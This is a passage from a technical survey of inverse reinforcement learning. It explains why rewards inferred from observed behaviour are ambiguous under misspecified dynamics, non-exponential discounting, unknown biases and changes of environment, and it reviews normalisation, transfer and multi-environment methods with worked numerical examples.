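Skalse and Abate prove the same limit of 0.5 for an observer who is wrong about the transition law, even if the error is arbitrarily small and affects only one action in one state. Here the limit arises because reward can be redistributed between an action's possible results.

They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under both functions, the average reward is 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or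 down, so no observer could tell the two functions apart by watching the robot. But an observer who believes that the robot never slips will think that going right is best under the first function and going left is best under the second.

Requiring that the reward not depend on the next state rules out redistribution, but shaping can still cause errors because its terms cancel only under the transition law the observer used. Suppose he believes that a good machine stays good 50 percent of the time when the manager runs it, but the true figure is 51 percent. With a discount factor of one half, a candidate reward whose potential differs by 2,000 between the two states will put the value of running a good machine off by 10 units, while the true advantage of running it over replacing the part is only 4. So here too the observer needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

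The same problem arises if the observer knows the true transition law but the controller doesn't. For example, a manager who wrongly believes that new parts often fail will plan with the wrong transition law, and an observer who assumes her beliefs are correct will misread her choices.

### Discounting that is not exponential

All of these models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting often fits people's behaviour better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate leave this case to future work in their article on misspecification, but treat it in a separate paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024).

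A hyperbolic discounter can change her mind just because time passes. Suppose a woman can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercise, with a reward of −16, and get the benefits one step later, with a reward of 30. Going home at any point has a reward of 0. With $k=1$, the weights on the three steps are 1, ½ and ⅓, so before buying she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once she has the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

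It is therefore no longer clear what acting optimally means for her. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A resolute agent sticks to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and expects to follow it, so she buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that she won't exercise, so she never buys the membership.

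Suppose she is naive, with Boltzmann noise at $\beta=1$. She buys the membership 73 percent of the time, and once she has it, she goes home 73 percent of the time. An observer who assumes exponential discounting will conclude that she likes buying memberships for their own sake, with a reward of 1 when the true reward is −1, and more data will only make him more confident of this.

Even an observer who knows exactly how she discounts and plans can't be sure what she wants. These two rewards lead to identical behaviour:

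| | Wants to exercise | Wants a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 2 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

If we try to help her by planning with exponential discounting and a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to buy the membership and then exercise under the first reward, or go home under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. They consider tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps and in which at least one choice affects the next state. For a naive or sophisticated agent with Boltzmann noise, the policy determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. But if the agent's weight on the next step differs from the discount factor we want to plan with, every reward has another that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies. This holds for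 resolute agents too.

As with the earlier theorems, the proof allows any reward. If we knew that nobody buys a gym membership for its own sake, we could rule out the second column. The theorems also assume that the observer knows the discount function. Skalse and Abate leave the case where he is wrong about it to future work.

### When nothing is known about the errors

In the gym example, it is also unclear whether the woman's plan or her later change of mind shows what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't answer such questions from behaviour alone, even if we prefer simple explanations.

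The model splits a person's behaviour into two unknown parts, her reward $R$ and her planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all her rationality and biases. The observer knows the environment and her whole policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never arise. A pair $(p,R)$ explains her behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

Every reward then fits some planner, since it can be paired with one that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the observer already knows everything she would do. He also can't choose a policy that keeps the loss small under every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that for any policy he might follow on her behalf, there is a reward under which his loss is at least half the largest loss possible under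 any policy and reward.

Some absurd explanations are simple, so the natural response of preferring the simplest explanation may not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann list three such explanations, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
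| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

In the second row, the person is perfectly rational and does exactly what she wants, while in the third she consistently does what she least wants.

A program for any pair that explains her behaviour, including the true one, becomes a program for $\pi$ if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A program for $\pi$ becomes a program for any of the three absurd pairs if we add a few more lines. So each absurd pair is at most slightly more complex than the true one.

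Negating both the planner and the reward in the true pair also gives a pair that produces the same behaviour. Let the planner $-p$ be defined by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, and the two minus signs add very little to the length of a program. Describing a person as pursuing her goals with certain biases is therefore about as simple as describing her as having the opposite goals and acting against them with the same biases.

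The choice matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. Suppose an assistant watches the optimal manager and accepts the explanation in the third row. To maximise the reward in that row, he replaces the parts of good machines and keeps running worn ones. Under the true rewards, he gets −4 starting from a good machine and −2 from a worn one, while the manager gets 4 and 0.

These complexity results depend on the programming language, because in a contrived one the true pair could have the shortest program of all. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign or finding a maximum take little code. Even then, explanations that are "about as simple" can differ in length. The usual simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about 1,000 times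 more probable, and the choice of language determines which explanation is shorter.

They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for her and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational across cultures, and even with their own earlier judgements, so describing someone's biases requires many choices that her behaviour doesn't settle. The conjecture is plausible but hard to test, and the result about the mirror image doesn't depend on it.

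Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the first row, since its planner takes no longer to run than $\pi$. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three rows, but not an explanation that uses the first row in some states and the second in others, because this spreads the complexity between the planner and the reward.

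### Assumptions that settle the question

People do infer each other's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because some of them are about what counts as a mistake.

Quite weak assumptions can be enough to recover a person's optimal policies. Suppose that in each state her most frequent action is the best one. This excludes the mirror image of a mostly rational person. If she also gives every action some probability, and the observer knows the discount factor and transition law, he can recover her optimal policies using Skalse and Abate's result about the Boltzmann model. But the assumption can be false. The woman with the gym membership usually goes home, even though she originally planned to exercise, and her behaviour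 alone doesn't determine whether going home is a mistake.

Looking inside the controller can provide further evidence about the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She calls. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If we could read the algorithm she uses, we might see which. But this works only if we know what the algorithm's variables stand for, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

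### Learning the planner from several tasks

We could also try to learn a person's biases from her behaviour in many tasks, assuming she plans the same way in all of them. Shah and colleagues (2019) developed two such methods, which *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes. The first trains a neural network with a built-in planning procedure on policies whose rewards are known, then searches for the reward that would make the network reproduce a new policy. The second estimates the planner and the bias jointly.

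When the rewards are unknown, having several tasks rules out only some of the absurd explanations. The first row of the table fails, because a planner that ignores the reward can't produce different policies for different goals in the same environment. The other two rows still work, with a new reward for each task. Negating both the planner and the rewards also works, since if $p(R_i)=\pi_i$ in every task, then $(-p)(-R_i)=\pi_i$ in every task. Something else therefore has to determine the sign. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an early version of this work, in which the learned planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the observed behaviour. They call it promising, but the starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which people roughly pursue their goals. Skalse and Abate add that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties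 with learning the planner and the reward in separate steps.

### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argued that a biased person can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. This is possible because a bias, like random mistakes, can make her choices depend on how much better one option is than another.

In the gym example, the membership costs 1 and has no value in itself, and the benefits of exercise are 30. We know these values and want to infer the cost of exercising, which is really 16. If a rational woman with a discount factor of 0.9 buys the membership and exercises, we learn only that the cost is below 25.9. If a naive hyperbolic discounter with $k=1$ buys the membership and then goes home, we learn that the cost is between 15 and 18. It is below 18 because the plan looked worthwhile when she bought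 the membership, and above 15 because she later chose not to exercise. Her inconsistency therefore leaves a range of 3 units, compared with about 26 for the rational woman.

But we need to know the bias precisely. If we assume $k=0.5$, the same behaviour implies a cost between 20 and 21. This range is even narrower, but it excludes the true cost, which was within the wide range we got from the rational woman. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of the bias was wrong, and smaller errors when it was closer to the truth. So a detailed model of someone's biases is useful only if we have good independent evidence for it.

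### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists face a version of this problem when they don't know what people believe. Suppose a worker is indifferent about taking a course that costs her 1 unit and may lead to a better job. If she thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting the job, the job must be worth 2 units to her. If she thinks the chance is 10 percent, it must be worth 10. Economists can infer only the product of the probability and the value from her choice.

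A common solution is to assume that people's beliefs are correct on average, which economists call rational expectations. Charles Manski argued in an influential 2004 article that economists should instead ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities. In this example, one survey answer would be enough to work out the value of the job. Asking the worker replaces an assumption about what she believes with two weaker ones, that she reports her beliefs accurately and that she acts on them. It doesn't help with other biases, since someone with correct beliefs may still plan badly.

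Another way to learn about people's beliefs is to watch them in tasks where we already know the reward. Any difference between their behaviour and the best policy must then come from their planning or their beliefs. Schwarzer and colleagues note that Reddy and colleagues (2018) used this method to estimate what people believed about the transition law.

### Training on behaviour with known rewards

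Schwarzer and colleagues take this idea further by dropping the model of the planner. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward in each case. The network receives a set of recorded trajectories and a state, and estimates the reward in that state.

With unlimited training data, the prediction provably converges to the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability given the behaviour. A policy that maximises this average reward also has the highest expected return possible given the behaviour. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right function and that training finds the best fit. It also assumes that the behaviour the network later interprets comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

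They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. They scored each resulting policy by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal it removed, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for those trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 0 or less.

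In another test, the arm in the demonstrations headed for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The method still led to nearly optimal policies when the right target could be worked out from the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the mirror-image case cannot be decided from behaviour alone, but here the network can learn from the known rewards that the arm goes the opposite way.

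With 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, the method also recovered nearly all the available reward in the small grid environments that Shah and colleagues had used. It did so for each of six kinds of biased agent, with and without added noise, and matched or beat their method in every case.

However, the method needs a lot of labelled data for harder tasks. With demonstrations that circled around the wrong position, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 with 80 training tasks instead of 1,280 and 100 labelled states per task instead of 10,000. The score for reaching a target fell from 0.93 to 0.50. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

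With people, the main difficulty is getting the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues took them from a simulator, where the true reward is known. Researchers could assign goals to volunteers and record how they pursue them, but they would have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals. A volunteer might plan more carefully for an experimenter than for herself, and researchers could not detect the difference from data on assigned goals alone.

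## What can be guaranteed from a single environment

If a controller is soft-optimal, every reward that fits its policy ranks policies correctly in the environment where the observer watched the controller. In a new environment, these rewards can lead to very different policies, and the observer has to make further assumptions to choose among the rewards.

### What it means for a reward to transfer

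Suppose the observer infers a reward $\hat r$ under a transition law $P$, and the law then changes to $\tilde P$. He finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$ under the new law, and we score it with the true reward $r$. If $J_{\tilde P}(\pi;r)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under the new law, his value loss is

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde P}(\pi;r)-J_{\tilde P}(\hat\pi;r), \qquad \hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi J_{\tilde P}(\pi;\hat r).$$

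If several policies are equally good under $\hat r$, we take the one with the largest loss. The reward transfers to the new environment if this loss is small.

Copying the controller's policy instead tests how well its old behaviour works under the new law. When the manager's supplier could deliver only used parts, optimising the log-probability reward gave a total of −4, compared with −3.4 for a copy of her old soft-optimal policy and −2 for the best policy. Optimising an inferred reward can therefore give a worse result than copying the old policy.

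Some changes don't require the reward to transfer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) considers a soft-optimal agent who loses some of her options or becomes more or less random, while the transition law and discount factor stay the same. The log-probability reward then correctly predicts her new behaviour and how much reward she gains or loses. This is because shaping terms cancel under the old transition law whichever actions she is allowed to take. We could therefore predict what doctors would do without a certain drug, as long as patients responded to the other treatments as before.

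### How a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

In the two-state example, a controller that stays or switches with equal probability fits both a constant reward and a shaped one that gives 0.31 for staying in B and 9.31 for switching there. If the dynamics change so that "switch" in B leaves the controller in B, a soft-optimal controller under the constant reward still chooses each action with probability 0.5. Under the shaped reward, it chooses "switch" in B with probability about 0.9999, because both actions now lead to the same state and "switch" gives 9 more reward.

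If the shaped reward is the true one, the best policy starting from B now gets 93.1. An observer who had chosen the constant reward would see no difference between the actions, and would get 3.1 if he always stayed.

To see where the 9 units come from, write the shaped reward as $r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')$. We can rearrange this as

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Big[w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')\Big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)w(s').$$

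The term in square brackets is shaping under the new law, so it does not change which policy is optimal. The last term acts like a real reward. In the example, $w$ is 0 in A and 10 in B, and switching in B now leads to B instead of A, so the extra reward is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9.

The last term is zero for every possible new law only if $w$ is the same in all states, in which case shaping just adds a constant to the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that an inferred reward gives exactly the right policy under every transition law in an open set only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. An open set contains, along with each law, all sufficiently similar laws.

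For soft-optimal controllers with at least two actions in every state, there is a short proof. Suppose two rewards lead to the same policy under every law in the set. Under any of these laws, they differ by shaping with some $w$. If $w$ is not constant, we can slightly change where one action in one state leads, so that the average of $w$ over its next states changes. Under the changed law, the rewards differ by shaping with $w$ plus a nonzero extra reward on that action alone. If the policies still agree, the extra reward must also be shaping under the changed law, with some function $u$. Every state has another action with no extra reward, so $u(s)$ equals $\gamma$ times an average of $u$ over next states. The largest absolute value of $u$ is then at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $u$ is zero everywhere, and so is the extra reward. This contradiction shows that $w$ must be constant.

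The theorem requires exact agreement between policies optimised with a bonus for randomness. If someone optimises the reward exactly, without that bonus, the best action stays best until the extra reward exceeds its margin over the others. A reward that is slightly wrong can therefore still transfer to environments close enough to the original.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the ambiguity can extend beyond shaping. For soft-optimal controllers, shaping is the only ambiguity because the entropy bonus gives every action some probability. Other bonuses, such as the sparse Tsallis entropy, can give bad actions zero probability, so the observer again learns only that those actions are bad enough to avoid.

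Limits on the controller's behaviour cause a further problem. Suppose a delivery driver maximises her earnings subject to a limit on her average fuel use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a suitable bonus for acting randomly, she behaves exactly as if she had no limit but paid a fixed price for fuel. An observer who doesn't know about the limit will infer a reward that includes this price. But the price depends on how hard the limit is to meet. If a new road makes it easy to meet, the price falls to zero, but the inferred reward still includes the old price.

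### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer with only one environment has to supply the missing number for each state by assumption.

A common assumption is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. All actions in a state then have the same immediate reward, so any difference in their probabilities must come from where they lead. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ and temperature $\alpha$, this means

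$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,b)\big)v(s').$$

These are linear equations in the unknown soft values $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if the equations have a solution. When they do, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the solution is too.

In the original two-state environment, equal probabilities imply $v(A)=v(B)$, so the observer concludes that the reward is constant. This is correct if the true reward depends only on the state. If the true reward is the shaped one, the observer reaches the same conclusion and wrongly predicts a probability of 0.5 in the changed environment, and he cannot detect the error from the behaviour he saw.

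Sometimes the behaviour does contradict the assumption that the reward is state-only. In the machine example, a state-only reward that explains why the manager replaces worn parts 70 percent of the time would also make her replace good ones 61 percent of the time. She does so only 1.7 percent of the time, so her reward must depend on her actions. When the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. This gives the observer a definite answer, but he already knows that the assumption behind it is false.

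The assumption also works only with suitable dynamics. Call two states linked if the controller can reach either one in a single step from some common state. If transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. This condition fails for a shopkeeper whose states alternate between mornings and afternoons. We could add 1 to her reward every morning and subtract $1/\gamma$ every afternoon without changing her choices.

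With random transitions, links are not enough. Suppose a farmer plants either a safe crop, which always gives a medium harvest, or a risky one, which gives a large or a small harvest with equal probability. Her reward depends only on the size of her last harvest. All three harvests are linked, but her choices reveal only how she values a medium harvest compared with the average of the other two. Raising the reward for a large harvest by 10 and lowering the reward for a small one by 10 would not change her choices. If a new crop let her choose between a large and a small harvest, acting on the inferred reward could lead her to choose the small one. Cao and colleagues show that links are enough if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities also equals the number of possible next states. The farmer has two such actions but three possible next states.

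Fu and colleagues (2018) relied on state-only rewards in adversarial IRL, a popular method that trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from an imitator's. The classifier's score has the form $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to recover the reward and $h$ to absorb the shaping. Kang shows that at a perfect equilibrium the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which ordinary statistics can estimate directly. The function $g$ is the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the links connect all states, and training reaches the equilibrium exactly. If any of these conditions fails, $g$ may be wrong.

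With random transitions, the equilibrium may not exist, because the score depends on which next state occurs and the action probability does not. Zhan and colleagues (2024) replaced $h(s')$ with its average over next states. Kang points out that the equation then has a solution, but not a unique one, so the farmer's reward would still be ambiguous.

For exactly optimal controllers, a state-only reward is still far from identified, as the two-state example showed. Amin and Singh therefore needed several environments, and even then they recovered the reward only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

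### Rewards that stay the same until a known deadline

As in linear-quadratic problems, a known deadline can remove the ambiguity. No future rewards affect the last decision, so a soft-optimal controller's behaviour at that point directly reveals the differences between immediate rewards. Its earlier decisions then show how it values the states it could reach.

Suppose the controller in the two-state environment starts in A, makes two decisions and receives no reward afterwards. The constant and shaped rewards, which led to the same behaviour with an infinite horizon, are now easy to tell apart. If the controller is in A at its last decision, it switches half the time under the constant reward. The shaped reward gives 9 less for switching in A than for staying, so under that reward the controller switches about once in 8,000 times.

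To recover the whole reward, let $V_1(s)$ be the soft value of state $s$ at the last decision, and set the temperature to 1. The rewards are then $r(s,a)=\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)$, where $\pi_1$ is the policy at that decision. The first decision gives the missing comparison between states:

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{switch}\mid A)}{\pi_0(\text{stay}\mid A)}=r(A,\text{switch})-r(A,\text{stay})+0.9\,\big(V_1(B)-V_1(A)\big).$$

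We already know the difference between the two rewards from the last decision, so we can solve for $V_1(B)-V_1(A)$. That determines all four rewards up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues (2021) found conditions for this to work when transitions are deterministic, and Cao and colleagues extended them to random transitions and any known final reward. Their first condition, full access, is that every state is possible at the last decision. The shopkeeper example does not meet this condition, because the number of steps from a given morning determines whether the last decision falls in a morning or an afternoon.

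Their other condition is full action-rank. Each fixed sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time spent in each state, and the condition requires as many linearly independent lists as there are states. In the example, staying first gives 1.9 units of time in A and none in B, while switching first gives 1 in A and 0.9 in B. These two lists are independent, so the condition holds. Cao and colleagues prove that, given full access, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the environment has full action-rank.

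If the reward can change from one step to the next, the ambiguity returns in full. Assuming the wrong final reward can also mislead the observer. Suppose the controller is indifferent between all actions but gets a bonus of 10 for ending in B, and the observer assumes there is no bonus. At the last decision, the controller almost always moves to B or stays there. At the first decision, it chooses evenly, since it can still reach B either way. The observer concludes that switching in A gives 9 more reward than staying. To explain the even choice at the first decision, he must also conclude that starting the last step in B is worth 10 less than starting it in A. With only two decisions, he can't observe anything that would reveal the mistake.

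The method also needs observations close to the deadline. With $m$ steps left, the values differ from the infinite-horizon values by an amount that shrinks like $\gamma^m$, so the observer learns little about the missing numbers from early decisions in a long task. The observer needs many runs of the task as well, because each step has a separate policy to estimate.

### Rewards built from known features

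The observer can instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose he knows that replacing a part costs the manager the same whether the machine is good or worn, but not how much. This leaves three unknown rewards instead of four. Shaping would change the two replacement costs by different amounts unless it added the same constant to every reward, so he can recover all the rewards up to an added constant. He then correctly predicts that, with used parts, the manager will replace the part 27 percent of the time.

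If the assumption is false, the observer's estimates of the other rewards will be wrong too. Suppose replacing a good part really costs 3 and replacing a worn one costs 2. The observer can still fit the manager's behaviour perfectly, but he infers that replacing a worn part is 1.5 units worse than running the machine, when the true difference is 1. He then predicts a replacement rate of 18 percent.

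In general, the weights are unique if the fitting loss curves in every direction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that checking this at any one set of weights is enough.

The paper also shows that, with $n$ independent trajectories, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks like $1/n$. If transitions are deterministic and the expert is exactly soft-optimal for some combination of the features, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

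This bound is more useful for imitation than for transfer, because it weights each direction of error by how strongly it affects behaviour in the original environment. If the curvature in one direction is a hundredth of that in another, the bound allows an error ten times as large there, and behaviour in a new environment may depend on that direction. If the expert isn't soft-optimal for any combination of the features, the estimate converges to the weights that best explain its behaviour. The paper bounds how well the resulting policy imitates the expert, but these weights needn't describe the expert's goal or predict what it would do elsewhere.

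### Choosing a reward is not discovering it

Econometricians usually resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. This is called an anchor action. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that it determines all the other rewards, and Kang gives a short proof. If the anchor action $a_s$ has known reward $g(s)$ and the temperature is 1, then

$$V(s)=g(s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)V(s').$$

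The soft values $V$ are the only unknowns in this equation, which has exactly one solution. For example, if we know that replacing a part has reward −2 in both states, we get $V(\text{good})=4.17$ and $V(\text{worn})=0.43$. The reward for running a worn machine is then $-1.22+0.43-\tfrac12\times0.43$, or −1, which is the true value.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the idea by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Any such rule selects exactly one reward that fits the behaviour. The table shows the reward that each of several rules selects for the soft-optimal manager, and how often that reward predicts she will replace a worn part when only used parts are available.

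| Rule | Good, run | Good, replace | Worn, run | Worn, replace | Predicted replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 27% |
| Replacing has reward 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Running has reward 0 | 0 | −3.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 84% |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | 2.21 | −2.21 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Log-probability reward | −0.02 | −4.08 | −1.22 | −0.35 | 70% |

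All five rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original environment. Setting the reward for replacement to zero gives the right prediction because the true reward for replacement happens to be −2 in both states, so this rule only adds 2 to every reward. Setting the reward for running to zero is just as convenient but gives a very wrong prediction, because the true reward for running a good machine is 4 higher than for running a worn one.

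Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This holds for behaviour in the original environment, but when someone uses the reward in another environment, the anchor becomes a claim about the controller that can be false. Van der Laan and colleagues state that the selected reward is the true one if the true reward satisfies the rule. The observer has to justify the rule with evidence other than the behaviour, such as the price of a part.

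### Estimating a normalised reward

The recent paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows how to estimate the selected reward with standard tools. The method first estimates the policy by predicting the expert's actions, then solves a linear equation for the values by repeated regression. An earlier method, DeepPQR, estimated part of the solution only from observations of the anchor action, so it was inaccurate when that action was rare. In simulations with 2,500 trajectories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced observations of the anchor action from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error in the reward then rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5.

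The same paper tests a way to replace an assumed anchor with data. If a second data set records average outcomes in each state but not which actions led to them, it gives the average reward in each state under the expert's policy, which is enough to select one reward. In a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 such extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the same method with an anchor action. Both rules held in the simulation, so the comparison shows the benefit of the extra data but not how much error a false rule would add.

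Van der Laan and colleagues go further and provide confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the value of a new policy. The intervals are valid for large samples even when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and the transition law, provided these estimates improve quickly enough as the sample grows.

Both papers assume that the expert is exactly soft-optimal and that the observer knows its discount factor. The data can't confirm the first assumption, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. If the expert makes decisions in another way, the methods still return a well-defined reward, but it may not be the expert's. The confidence intervals allow for sampling error, but not for a wrong model of the expert or a false normalisation. Nearly deterministic experts are also hard to learn from. In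 the error bound of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the part due to estimating the policy grows as one over the square root of the smallest action probability.

### Solving the old and new environments together

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study transfer directly in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use recordings of an expert in a source environment and data from a target environment, which need not come from an expert. The reward is the same in both environments, but the transition law, discount factor and temperature can differ. They again assume that the expert is exactly soft-optimal in the source environment, and use an anchor to select one reward.

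The coupled minimax estimator solves the equations for the source environment and the target problem together. It looks for values that keep the errors in both sets of equations small, even under the worst-case weighting. The more obvious, modular approach estimates the reward in the source environment first, then treats it as known when solving the target problem. If the first step doesn't solve its equations exactly, the remaining error carries directly into the target reward.

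A simplified case with one unknown shows why this helps. Suppose the source value solves $q=1+0.9q$, so $q=10$, but the fitting procedure stops at 9. The modular method passes 9 on to the target problem. At 9, the equation has an error of $1+0.9\times9-9=0.1$, and dividing this by $1-0.9$ gives 1, the missing amount. The coupled equations make this correction automatically, at least to first order, but they can't correct errors in the estimated transition law. If the estimated coefficient were 0.91 instead of 0.9, the corrected answer would be 11.1 rather than 10.

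Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. They created the target environment by changing how the patients responded, and used 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. At the lowest target temperature, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the value loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At the other two temperatures, the loss fell by about 4 and 1 percent. These losses include the randomness bonus, so they differ slightly from the value loss defined above.

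The small improvement is unsurprising, since a policy depends only on differences between actions, and the modular method already got most of these right. A variant of the coupled method had a mean squared error in the reward of 18.6, more than three times that of the modular method, yet its policy was slightly better. Error in the reward is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the value loss.

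Hao and colleagues also bound the value loss, but their bound shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bound requires the data to cover the states that the best target policy would visit.

All these guarantees concern the reward that the anchor selects. In the sepsis experiment, the anchor was the action of giving no treatment. If an observer of real doctors set the reward for this action to zero in every state, he would be assuming that an untreated hour has the same immediate value whether the patient is recovering or close to death. He could not discover from the doctors' choices in one hospital that this assumption was wrong, and with more data he would only become more certain of the policy it implied for the next hospital.

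## Guarantees from observing several environments

Observing behaviour in a single environment leaves one number per state undetermined, and observing it in a second environment can determine those numbers. Suppose the observer watches the soft-optimal manager under the original conditions, and then again when her supplier can deliver only used parts. In the second case a worn machine stays worn whatever she does, so her choice between running and replacing it depends only on the immediate rewards. She replaces it 27 percent of the time, from which the observer can infer that running it gives an immediate reward 1 higher than replacing it.

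In the original environment, she replaced the worn part 70.4 percent of the time. With temperature 1 and a discount factor of one half, this implies

$$r(\text{worn, run})-r(\text{worn, replace}) = -0.87+\tfrac12\big(v(\text{good})-v(\text{worn})\big),$$

where −0.87 is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The left-hand side is 1, so a good machine is worth 3.74 more than a worn one. This determines all four rewards up to an added constant, without any assumption about the cost of replacement. The observer only has to assume that the manager's rewards did not change when the supplier did.

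Observing several environments helps because shaping terms usually cancel under only one transition law, so each environment has its own set of reward changes that the observer can't detect there. After watching several environments, the observer can't detect only the changes that are in every set. Adding a constant to every reward is always one of these changes.

### Designing the environments

Amin and Singh studied an observer who can choose the environments. They assume that the agent is exactly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or also a square y on the way. An experimenter can rebuild the maze so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, the experimenter learns that it also values y, and something about how much.

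An observer who can impose any transition law needs only a few environments. He first looks for the states with the highest and lowest rewards. He groups the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, so its choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates.

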